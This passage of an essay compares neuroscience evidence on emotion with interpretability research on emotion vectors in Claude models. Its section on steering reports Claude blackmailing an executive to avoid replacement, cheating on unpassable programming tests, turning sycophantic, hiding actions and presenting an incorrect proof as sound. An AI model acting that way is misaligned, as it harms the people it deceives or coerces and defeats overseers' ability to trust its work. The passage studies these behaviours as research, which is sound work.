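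The human case that best fits this conclusion is a woman known as S.M., whose amygdalae were destroyed by a rare genetic disease. She showed no fear of snakes, spiders, horror films or a haunted house. But *Fear and Panic in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Damage* (Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues, 2013) reports that she had a panic attack after inhaling air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which briefly produces a feeling of suffocation. Two other patients, twins with the same kind of damage, also had panic attacks, but only three of twelve people without brain damage did.

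These patients could evidently still feel fear, so the amygdala isn't necessary for all fear. It may be necessary for recognising certain external dangers and turning that recognition into fear. This distinction fits Simon's list of triggers surprisingly well. S.M. had largely lost the response to threats in her surroundings, but a signal of urgent bodily need could still interrupt everything else. If the mind has several processes that detect different triggers but lead to the same state, losing one will abolish the emotion in some situations and leave it intact in others. Testing S.M. only with snakes and horror films would therefore have wrongly suggested that she could not feel fear.

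Three patients are a small sample, and because their disease is genetic, their brains may have had years to reorganise, so it's hard to say what an undamaged amygdala does during suffocation. It might contribute to panic, or it might normally help restrain it, which could explain why all three patients panicked. Either way, at least some human brains can produce panic without an amygdala.

Evidence from damage can also mislead when two abilities disappear together. The neurologist Antonio Damasio observed that certain frontal-lobe injuries impair both emotion and practical intelligence, and argued that intelligence requires emotion. Sloman points out that this doesn't follow, because both abilities may depend on a third mechanism that the injury destroyed. Similarly, a power cut stops both the lights and the refrigerator, even though the refrigerator doesn't depend on the lights.

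### A small nucleus with wide effects

The locus coeruleus, a nucleus in the brainstem, is the clearest example of a small source with wide effects. In humans it contains only tens of thousands of neurons, less than one in a million of the brain's total, yet it is the main source of noradrenaline in the forebrain. Its fibres reach most of the cortex, as well as the hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and spinal cord. Fellous describes how noradrenaline fibres from the locus coeruleus and nearby areas spread through several layers of the prefrontal cortex and appear to adjust how excitable its neurons are.

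So the basic arrangement that signal theories require exists. But the locus coeruleus also helps regulate wakefulness and attention, and it is active in pleasant situations as well as frightening ones, so it isn't the source of one particular emotion. It could supply the urgency of an emotion while other systems determine whether it is fear or excitement. Its effects also aren't completely uniform, since Fellous notes that its prefrontal connections are more selective in primates than in rats.

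Damage to a source like this can affect processes far from it. Destroying the brainstem nucleus could alter memory in the hippocampus and planning in the prefrontal cortex. Damaging the hippocampus might remove the signal's effect on memory but leave the rest of the emotion intact. The emotion would look localized in the first case and distributed in the second, even though the system is the same.

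### A broadcast and what follows it

Recordings from many places in the brain at once can show how an emotional response develops over time. Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025), in *Conserved Brain-Wide Emergence of Emotional Response from Sensory Experience in Humans and Mice*, gave people and mice brief puffs of air to the eye, which are unpleasant but harmless. The people were hospital patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

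People and mice blinked at each puff and then tended to keep closing their eyes protectively. In both species, the brain's response had two phases. Signals about the puff spread through the brain within roughly the first 200 milliseconds. A slower pattern of activity then lasted several hundred milliseconds more and involved a more specific set of areas.

The researchers then gave them ketamine, a drug that can make people feel detached from what is happening to them. The rapid broadcast and the reflexive blink persisted, but the slower activity faded sooner, protective eye closing decreased, and people found the puffs less unpleasant. The broadcast alone was therefore not enough for the usual emotional response, which seems to have depended on activity that continued after the broadcast.

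The first phase resembles the alarm of a signal theory, and the second the sustained state that coordination theories describe. But persistence alone doesn't favour coordination theories, because Oatley and Johnson-Laird also expected a mode to last, and a small source might have kept the slower activity going. Ketamine acts in many parts of the brain, so the experiment can't show whether such a source exists. Findings about a mild annoyance lasting about a second may also not generalize well to grief or rage.

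The drug weakened the emotional response without removing any region, which matters when inferring location from damage. It changed how long activity lasted. A study that compared only which areas responded to the puff could have found the same areas with and without the drug, and missed the change in duration. To find out whether a small source sustains the response, researchers would need to let the broadcast happen and then silence one candidate, such as the locus coeruleus, during the second phase.

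## Do emotion directions in language models modulate processing globally?

Emotion directions can change what a language model decides as well as how it sounds. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, where adding these directions changed which tasks the model preferred, how often it cheated on programming tests and how often it tried blackmail in a simulated company. This may not count as global modulation, because the directions seem to track the emotion relevant to each phrase, and nobody has found a lasting emotional state behind them.

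### From emotional words to emotional situations

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 171 emotions, such as "blissful" and "vindictive", using the story method that Hollowell later copied. They call these directions emotion vectors. They took most of their measurements at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

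The vectors respond to different things at different depths. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening, and asks for more. Early layers show no clear difference between the two. In later layers, the "terrified" vector is more active for the overdose, even though the user sounds equally cheerful in both cases. Similarly, early layers respond to an emotion word whether or not the user feels that emotion, but by the late layers the response to the negated version has dropped to nearly zero.

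Later layers also carry emotion forward from earlier in the conversation. For example, a user says their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. Early layers show almost no difference between the versions during this description. In later layers, the "happy" vector stays slightly more active in the "good" version, and the gap widens just before Claude replies.

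Sofroniew and colleagues compared 14 layers from the central part of the model and found that the emotions were arranged similarly relative to one another from the early-middle layers onward. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found a sharper transition at layers 22 to 26 of 46, followed by a stretch of layers in which the arrangement hardly changed. Layers with similar arrangements can still hold different information. For example, "afraid" can lie close to "terrified" both in a layer that responds to frightening words and in one that responds to a dangerous dose of a drug.

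### What steering changes

Sofroniew and colleagues measured Claude's preferences by having it choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, such as explaining science in simple terms or helping someone commit fraud. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. They then steered with one emotion vector at a time on the words describing only half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

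On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would win about 77% of the time after the first change and 15% after the second. These shifts are modest compared with the range of scores, from 521 to 2,885. With a gain of 212 points, helping with fraud (583) would still score below formatting spreadsheets (1,374).

Other experiments applied the vectors throughout a longer task. In the blackmail test, Claude plays a company's email assistant. It learns that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In the reward-hacking test, it receives programming tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass, and it can either admit this or cheat. The table shows how often it blackmailed or cheated. Strength is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the residual stream's average length.

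| Behaviour and strength | Vector | Subtracted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, 0.05 | Desperate | 0% | 72% |
| Blackmail, 0.05 | Calm | 66% | 0% |
| Cheating, 0.1 | Desperate | About 5% | About 70% |
| Cheating, 0.1 | Calm | About 65% | About 10% |

Without steering, the blackmail rate was 22%. The team ran this experiment on an earlier snapshot of the model because the final version was too good at recognising the scenario as a test.

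The effects differed by emotion, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. "Happy" and "sad" both lowered the blackmail rate, so whether an emotion is pleasant can't explain the results either. A little anger raised the rate, but under strong anger Claude told the whole company about the affair, losing its leverage. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made Claude more sycophantic (more willing to go along with a user's mistaken beliefs), while subtracting them made it harsher. For example, when a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters, Claude normally disagreed politely, but with "loving" added it called the ability a gift.

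The same kind of vector therefore influences much more than tone, including choices between tasks, strategy under pressure and honesty towards users. However, steering strongly affected preferences only in the middle layers, although the vectors' activity predicted preferences about equally well at other depths. The signal seems to be readable in many layers but to influence preferences in only some of them.

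Steering at the end of the network appears to do less. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) added emotion directions to the final residual stream of three models. The replies became more emotional in wording but largely kept their content. We would expect this because the only step left at that point is to turn the stream into scores for the next token.

### How much do the vectors do unaided?

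Steering imposes an activation from outside, so it shows what a vector can do but not how strongly the vector acts without steering. The preference experiment used a steering strength of 0.5, while the natural readings of the "blissful" vector across the 64 activities ranged from −0.019 to 0.038. If these readings are cosine similarities, as in several of the team's other measurements, the steering strength was almost nine times the width of that range.

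At that strength, steering also began to distort the model's descriptions of activities. When steered with "blissful" at 0.3 and asked to describe defrauding elderly people, Claude called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, Claude no longer mentioned the fraud and offered to help make someone's day brighter. Part of the 212-point gain may therefore come from Claude misreading the options.

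The preference experiment is also weaker evidence for a global state than it looks. The team added the emotion direction at the words for one activity, and Claude then tended to prefer that activity to an unsteered one. A good mood would make both options more attractive. The steering is closer to a label on one option, which later layers use when comparing the two.

The blackmail and cheating results don't have this problem, because the steering lasted throughout each task and was much weaker. Unsteered runs also provide some evidence. Across six versions of the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector was more active in the versions that led to more blackmail. In one programming task, its activity rose as Claude's attempts failed, then fell once the cheating solution passed. But six versions is a small sample, and whatever made a version more desperate might have encouraged blackmail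 in a way that didn't involve the vector.

Peiris (2026) develops this objection in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*. On this view, the model represents situations, such as having few options left, and the emotion vectors capture only the part of the situation that people describe in emotional language. Peiris draws on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common and vectors for negative emotions made them rarer. A "perfectionist" vector, which represents a personality trait, had the same effect as the paranoia vector.

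Peiris also points out that adding "desperate" increased cheating without making Claude's text sound desperate. I think this argument would be weak if applied to a human, since a desperate person can write a calm email, and the theories in the previous section don't require an emotion to show. The perfectionism result is more troubling, because it suggests that emotion vectors may be one of several ways to make a model more careful. Peiris proposes reading the emotion vectors during episodes in which the model concealed its actions. If they don't change while features for concealment are active, something outside the emotion directions is probably causing the behaviour.

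### Is there a lasting emotional state?

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for persistent emotional states in Claude, like the sadness that stays with a person who reads a cheerful sentence just after getting terrible news, and did not find them.

The researchers first tested whose emotion the vectors represent. In dialogues where a human and an AI assistant had independent emotions, they found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly perpendicular set for the other party's. Neither set was specific to the assistant, since the directions stayed almost the same when generic characters replaced the two speakers. An active "afraid" vector may therefore represent the user's fear in one sentence, Claude's in the next and a fictional character's in a third.

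The team then trained a probe to detect a speaker's underlying emotion even when the speaker doesn't show it. Each dialogue came with a description of that emotion, such as the desperation of someone who has missed a promotion and hides it from a colleague. The probe chose among 15 emotions, so random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. Its accuracy was 76% for hidden emotions and 39% when the conversation was about a neutral topic. But its readings on ordinary documents were very low, and the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content. The team concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training data.

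The 39% score in the neutral condition is still almost six times chance. That condition used existing dialogues, so the emotion shouldn't have affected their wording, as it may have in the other conditions, where a model was given the speaker's real emotion when it wrote the dialogue. The score therefore suggests that some trace of the emotion remained in Claude's activations during an unrelated conversation. That trace might be a lasting state, or attention heads might have retrieved it from the description at the start.

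Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the persistence of an emotional state may be the wrong test for a transformer. Brains maintain a state through continuing activity and chemical changes, whereas a transformer can look up an earlier emotion whenever it becomes relevant. Claude could therefore behave consistently throughout a conversation by repeatedly activating similar emotion vectors. They also say their probes might have missed a lasting state that is nonlinear or spread across the stored keys and values that attention reads.

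Their reply is right that an emotion can be stored without being constantly active. The grief of Sloman's chess player is also inactive for long periods. But being able to look something up isn't enough for an emotional state, since a model can also look up a telephone number from earlier in the conversation. Grief affects how a person handles things unrelated to the loss. To show the same in a model, researchers would have to give it distressing news, move on to an unrelated decision, such as a choice between two bets, and check whether the news still affects the choice.

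Stored keys and values can hold information that the visible text does not. In *MEMENTO* (2026), a model summarises each block of its reasoning and then loses access to the block, but it keeps the summary's keys and values, which it computed while the block was still visible. When the researchers recomputed these from the summaries alone, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, although the summaries' words were identical. The experiment did not involve emotion, but it shows how a mood could in principle outlast the passage that caused it without appearing in the text.

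### How far an emotion direction can reach

The structure of a transformer limits what any emotion direction can modulate. If each layer counts as one step, something written at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ can affect layer $\ell'$ at position $t'$ only if

$$\ell'>\ell \quad\text{and}\quad t'\ge t$$

Within one position, an emotion signal passes to higher layers through the residual stream. It reaches later positions only through attention heads in those higher layers. A fear signal that first appears two-thirds of the way up the network can therefore influence the top third, but not how the lower layers process the next word. Noradrenaline, by contrast, can affect both early and late stages of processing because the locus coeruleus sends fibres to both.

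Information from the upper layers can return to the lower layers only through the text. Each word the model writes enters at the bottom and passes through every layer. This channel is narrow, but a choice among 100,000 tokens can carry up to about 17 bits, and selecting one of Oatley and Johnson-Laird's five modes takes only about 2.3 bits, so a single token such as "WAIT" could be enough to pass on a state of alarm.

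The kind of feedback Lewis describes is even more restricted, because each step of the loop in a transformer has to happen in a higher layer than the last. A 32-layer model can therefore complete at most 32 steps, however long its input, unless it generates text and then processes it as input. Models that reason at length before answering do this constantly, so their emotional feedback, if they have any, probably runs largely through the text they generate.

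### Emotional tone and attention

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that Claude's emotion vectors do not qualify as emotions because they change outputs without reorganising the processing that produces them. Fear narrows a person's attention and speeds up decisions, whereas a model performs the same fixed sequence of operations for every token.

The operations are fixed, but their results aren't. If an attention head's query is $q=W_Qx$ and the key of an earlier token $j$ is $k_j$, then, ignoring normalisation, adding an amount $\alpha$ of an emotion direction $v$ to the residual stream $x$ changes the score for their match by

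$$\Delta s_j=\frac{\alpha\,(W_Qv)\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key. If the change is larger for threatening words than for others, the head will attend more to threats. If it is the same for every token, nothing happens, because only differences between scores matter. Whether emotion narrows a model's attention is therefore something to measure, and the steering experiments on Claude didn't measure it.

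Decision speed can also be measured. Every token passes through the same number of layers, but a model can write more or fewer tokens before it acts. According to Peiris, the Mythos Preview experiments found that emotion vectors changed both how much the model deliberated and how often it acted destructively. The change in deliberation could be the kind of change that Goldenberg and Gross say is missing.

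The most direct evidence on attention comes from *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (Reichman, Avsian and colleagues, 2026), by the group that had earlier counted emotion-selective neurons. The team collected passages from old books, sorted them into nine categories of tone and wrote factual questions about them with the help of language models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 48% of the questions correctly for neutral passages but only 31% for angry ones. The team summarised the model's attention patterns with measures such as how far attention reaches and how evenly it spreads. A classifier using only these measures identified a passage's tone with 86% accuracy. Attention reached furthest in excited passages and stayed closer in sad ones.

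These are correlations, and the passages differ in more than emotion. They contain different words, and attention depends on words whether or not they are emotional. They also differ in length. Neutral passages averaged 177 words, compared with 44 to 77 for the other categories. Attention spread evenly over 177 words has an entropy almost two bits higher than attention spread evenly over the 48 words of a typical angry passage. Length can't explain everything, since the sad passages were longer than the excited ones but had more concentrated attention. But length could still account for much of the classifier's success.

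Reichman and colleagues also trained models to keep the non-emotional part of their activations similar when the same passage appeared in different tones. This often improved question answering on other datasets, which hints that tone interferes with comprehension. But when they trained and tested on the new emotional passages, the method scored 5 to 8 points below ordinary fine-tuning. They didn't test whether an emotion direction causes the shifts in attention. An experiment could test this by adding the direction while keeping the text fixed, then comparing the attention patterns with those from equally large random directions.

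### Breadth and control

The breadth of these effects supports signal theories more than coordination theories. Adding a single vector can alter a model's preferences, strategy and honesty. However, the evidence for effects on attention is only correlational, and none of these experiments tested memory. Coordination theories also require the affected processes to influence one another, which the experiments on Claude can't show because they measured each behaviour separately.

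Under a signal theory, breadth depends on the layer where the signal is produced, not on how many neurons produce it. One neuron in layer 5 can influence more of the network than five thousand in layer 28, because more layers come after it. Under a coordination theory, a localized origin could matter. If a few neurons caused all the changes directly, the changes would be parallel effects of one cause and might not count as coordination.

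Control means changing the system's priorities and displacing what it was doing. Steering with the "desperate" vector does this in the blackmail test, where Claude usually decides that none of the emails needs a response but, with the vector added, sets out to save itself. In the programming tests, Claude still aims to pass and changes only its method, which is a weaker form of control. A signal theorist could accept the blackmail result as a change of mode, with the reservation that the researchers supplied the signal. The number of neurons that normally produce the signal wouldn't matter to this theorist.

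According to Scherer and Lewis, control should come from the whole pattern of interacting parts. The closest example in Claude is a transcript in which the team had subtracted the "calm" vector and Claude's reasoning grew more frantic as it went on. This looks like self-amplification, but the team steered the model throughout, so the vector alone could have sustained the panic. Coordination would be more likely if the panic continued after its localized source became inactive, and less likely if it stopped.

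### Duration and trigger

The evidence for both groups of theories is weakest on duration. The vectors change from phrase to phrase. The anniversary example shows some carry-over, but only for about twenty words and in a conversation that was still about the marriage. If recall through attention counts as persistence, a signal theory could still be right, because a stored signal can set the same mode again at each new token. Coordination theories require the parts to sustain one another, which in a transformer would have to happen mostly through the written text.

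Researchers could test this by steering Claude towards desperation for the first few hundred words of its reasoning and then stopping. If the desperation fades at once, it depended on continued steering. If it lasts, they could recompute the stored keys and values from the written words alone, as in *MEMENTO*. If the desperation is still there, the text is enough to sustain it. Otherwise, it depended on the hidden states.

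For this question, where in the text the emotion originates matters more than how many neurons produce it. If only a single full stop carried the signal, blocking attention to that token would end the state, but the state would survive if hundreds of later tokens also carried the signal. Survival would fit a coordination theory better, though a signal theory could explain it as many copies of one signal.

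The trigger has to matter to the system's own goals. Claude's "desperate" vector rose when its code failed the tests, and in another session when it noticed that it had used up much of its token budget. Both fit Oatley and Johnson-Laird's idea that emotions follow changes in how a plan is going. Peiris's alternative, that the vector tracks an agent with narrowing options, describes almost the same trigger. The two readings differ mainly on whether the vector then drives the behaviour.

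In one Mythos Preview episode, activation of the vectors for hope and satisfaction rose while the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers this anomalous for an emotion, since the model had achieved nothing. But people also feel relieved when they wrongly believe they have solved a problem. The trigger is the system's estimate of its progress, which can be mistaken.

A more serious difficulty is that the same vectors respond to other people's troubles. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector became very active when the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair secret, before Claude had considered its own position. Both groups of theories require the event to matter to the system that has the emotion, and a representation of someone else's desperation doesn't meet that condition. Researchers could test whether this representation affects Claude's behavior by rewriting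 only the executive's messages, making them calm in one version and desperate in another, and leaving the threat to Claude unchanged. If the desperate version led to more blackmail, the representation of the executive's emotion would be affecting the decisions the model makes as Claude.

The origin of the signal doesn't settle this either. A small or large group of neurons could detect threats to Claude's task, and under coordination theories either would be a trigger for the emotion. A localized detector would mainly make the question easier to study, because researchers could check whether the same neurons respond to Claude's failed tests and to the executive's panic. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't trace their vectors to individual neurons or heads, so researchers have yet to make that comparison for Claude.
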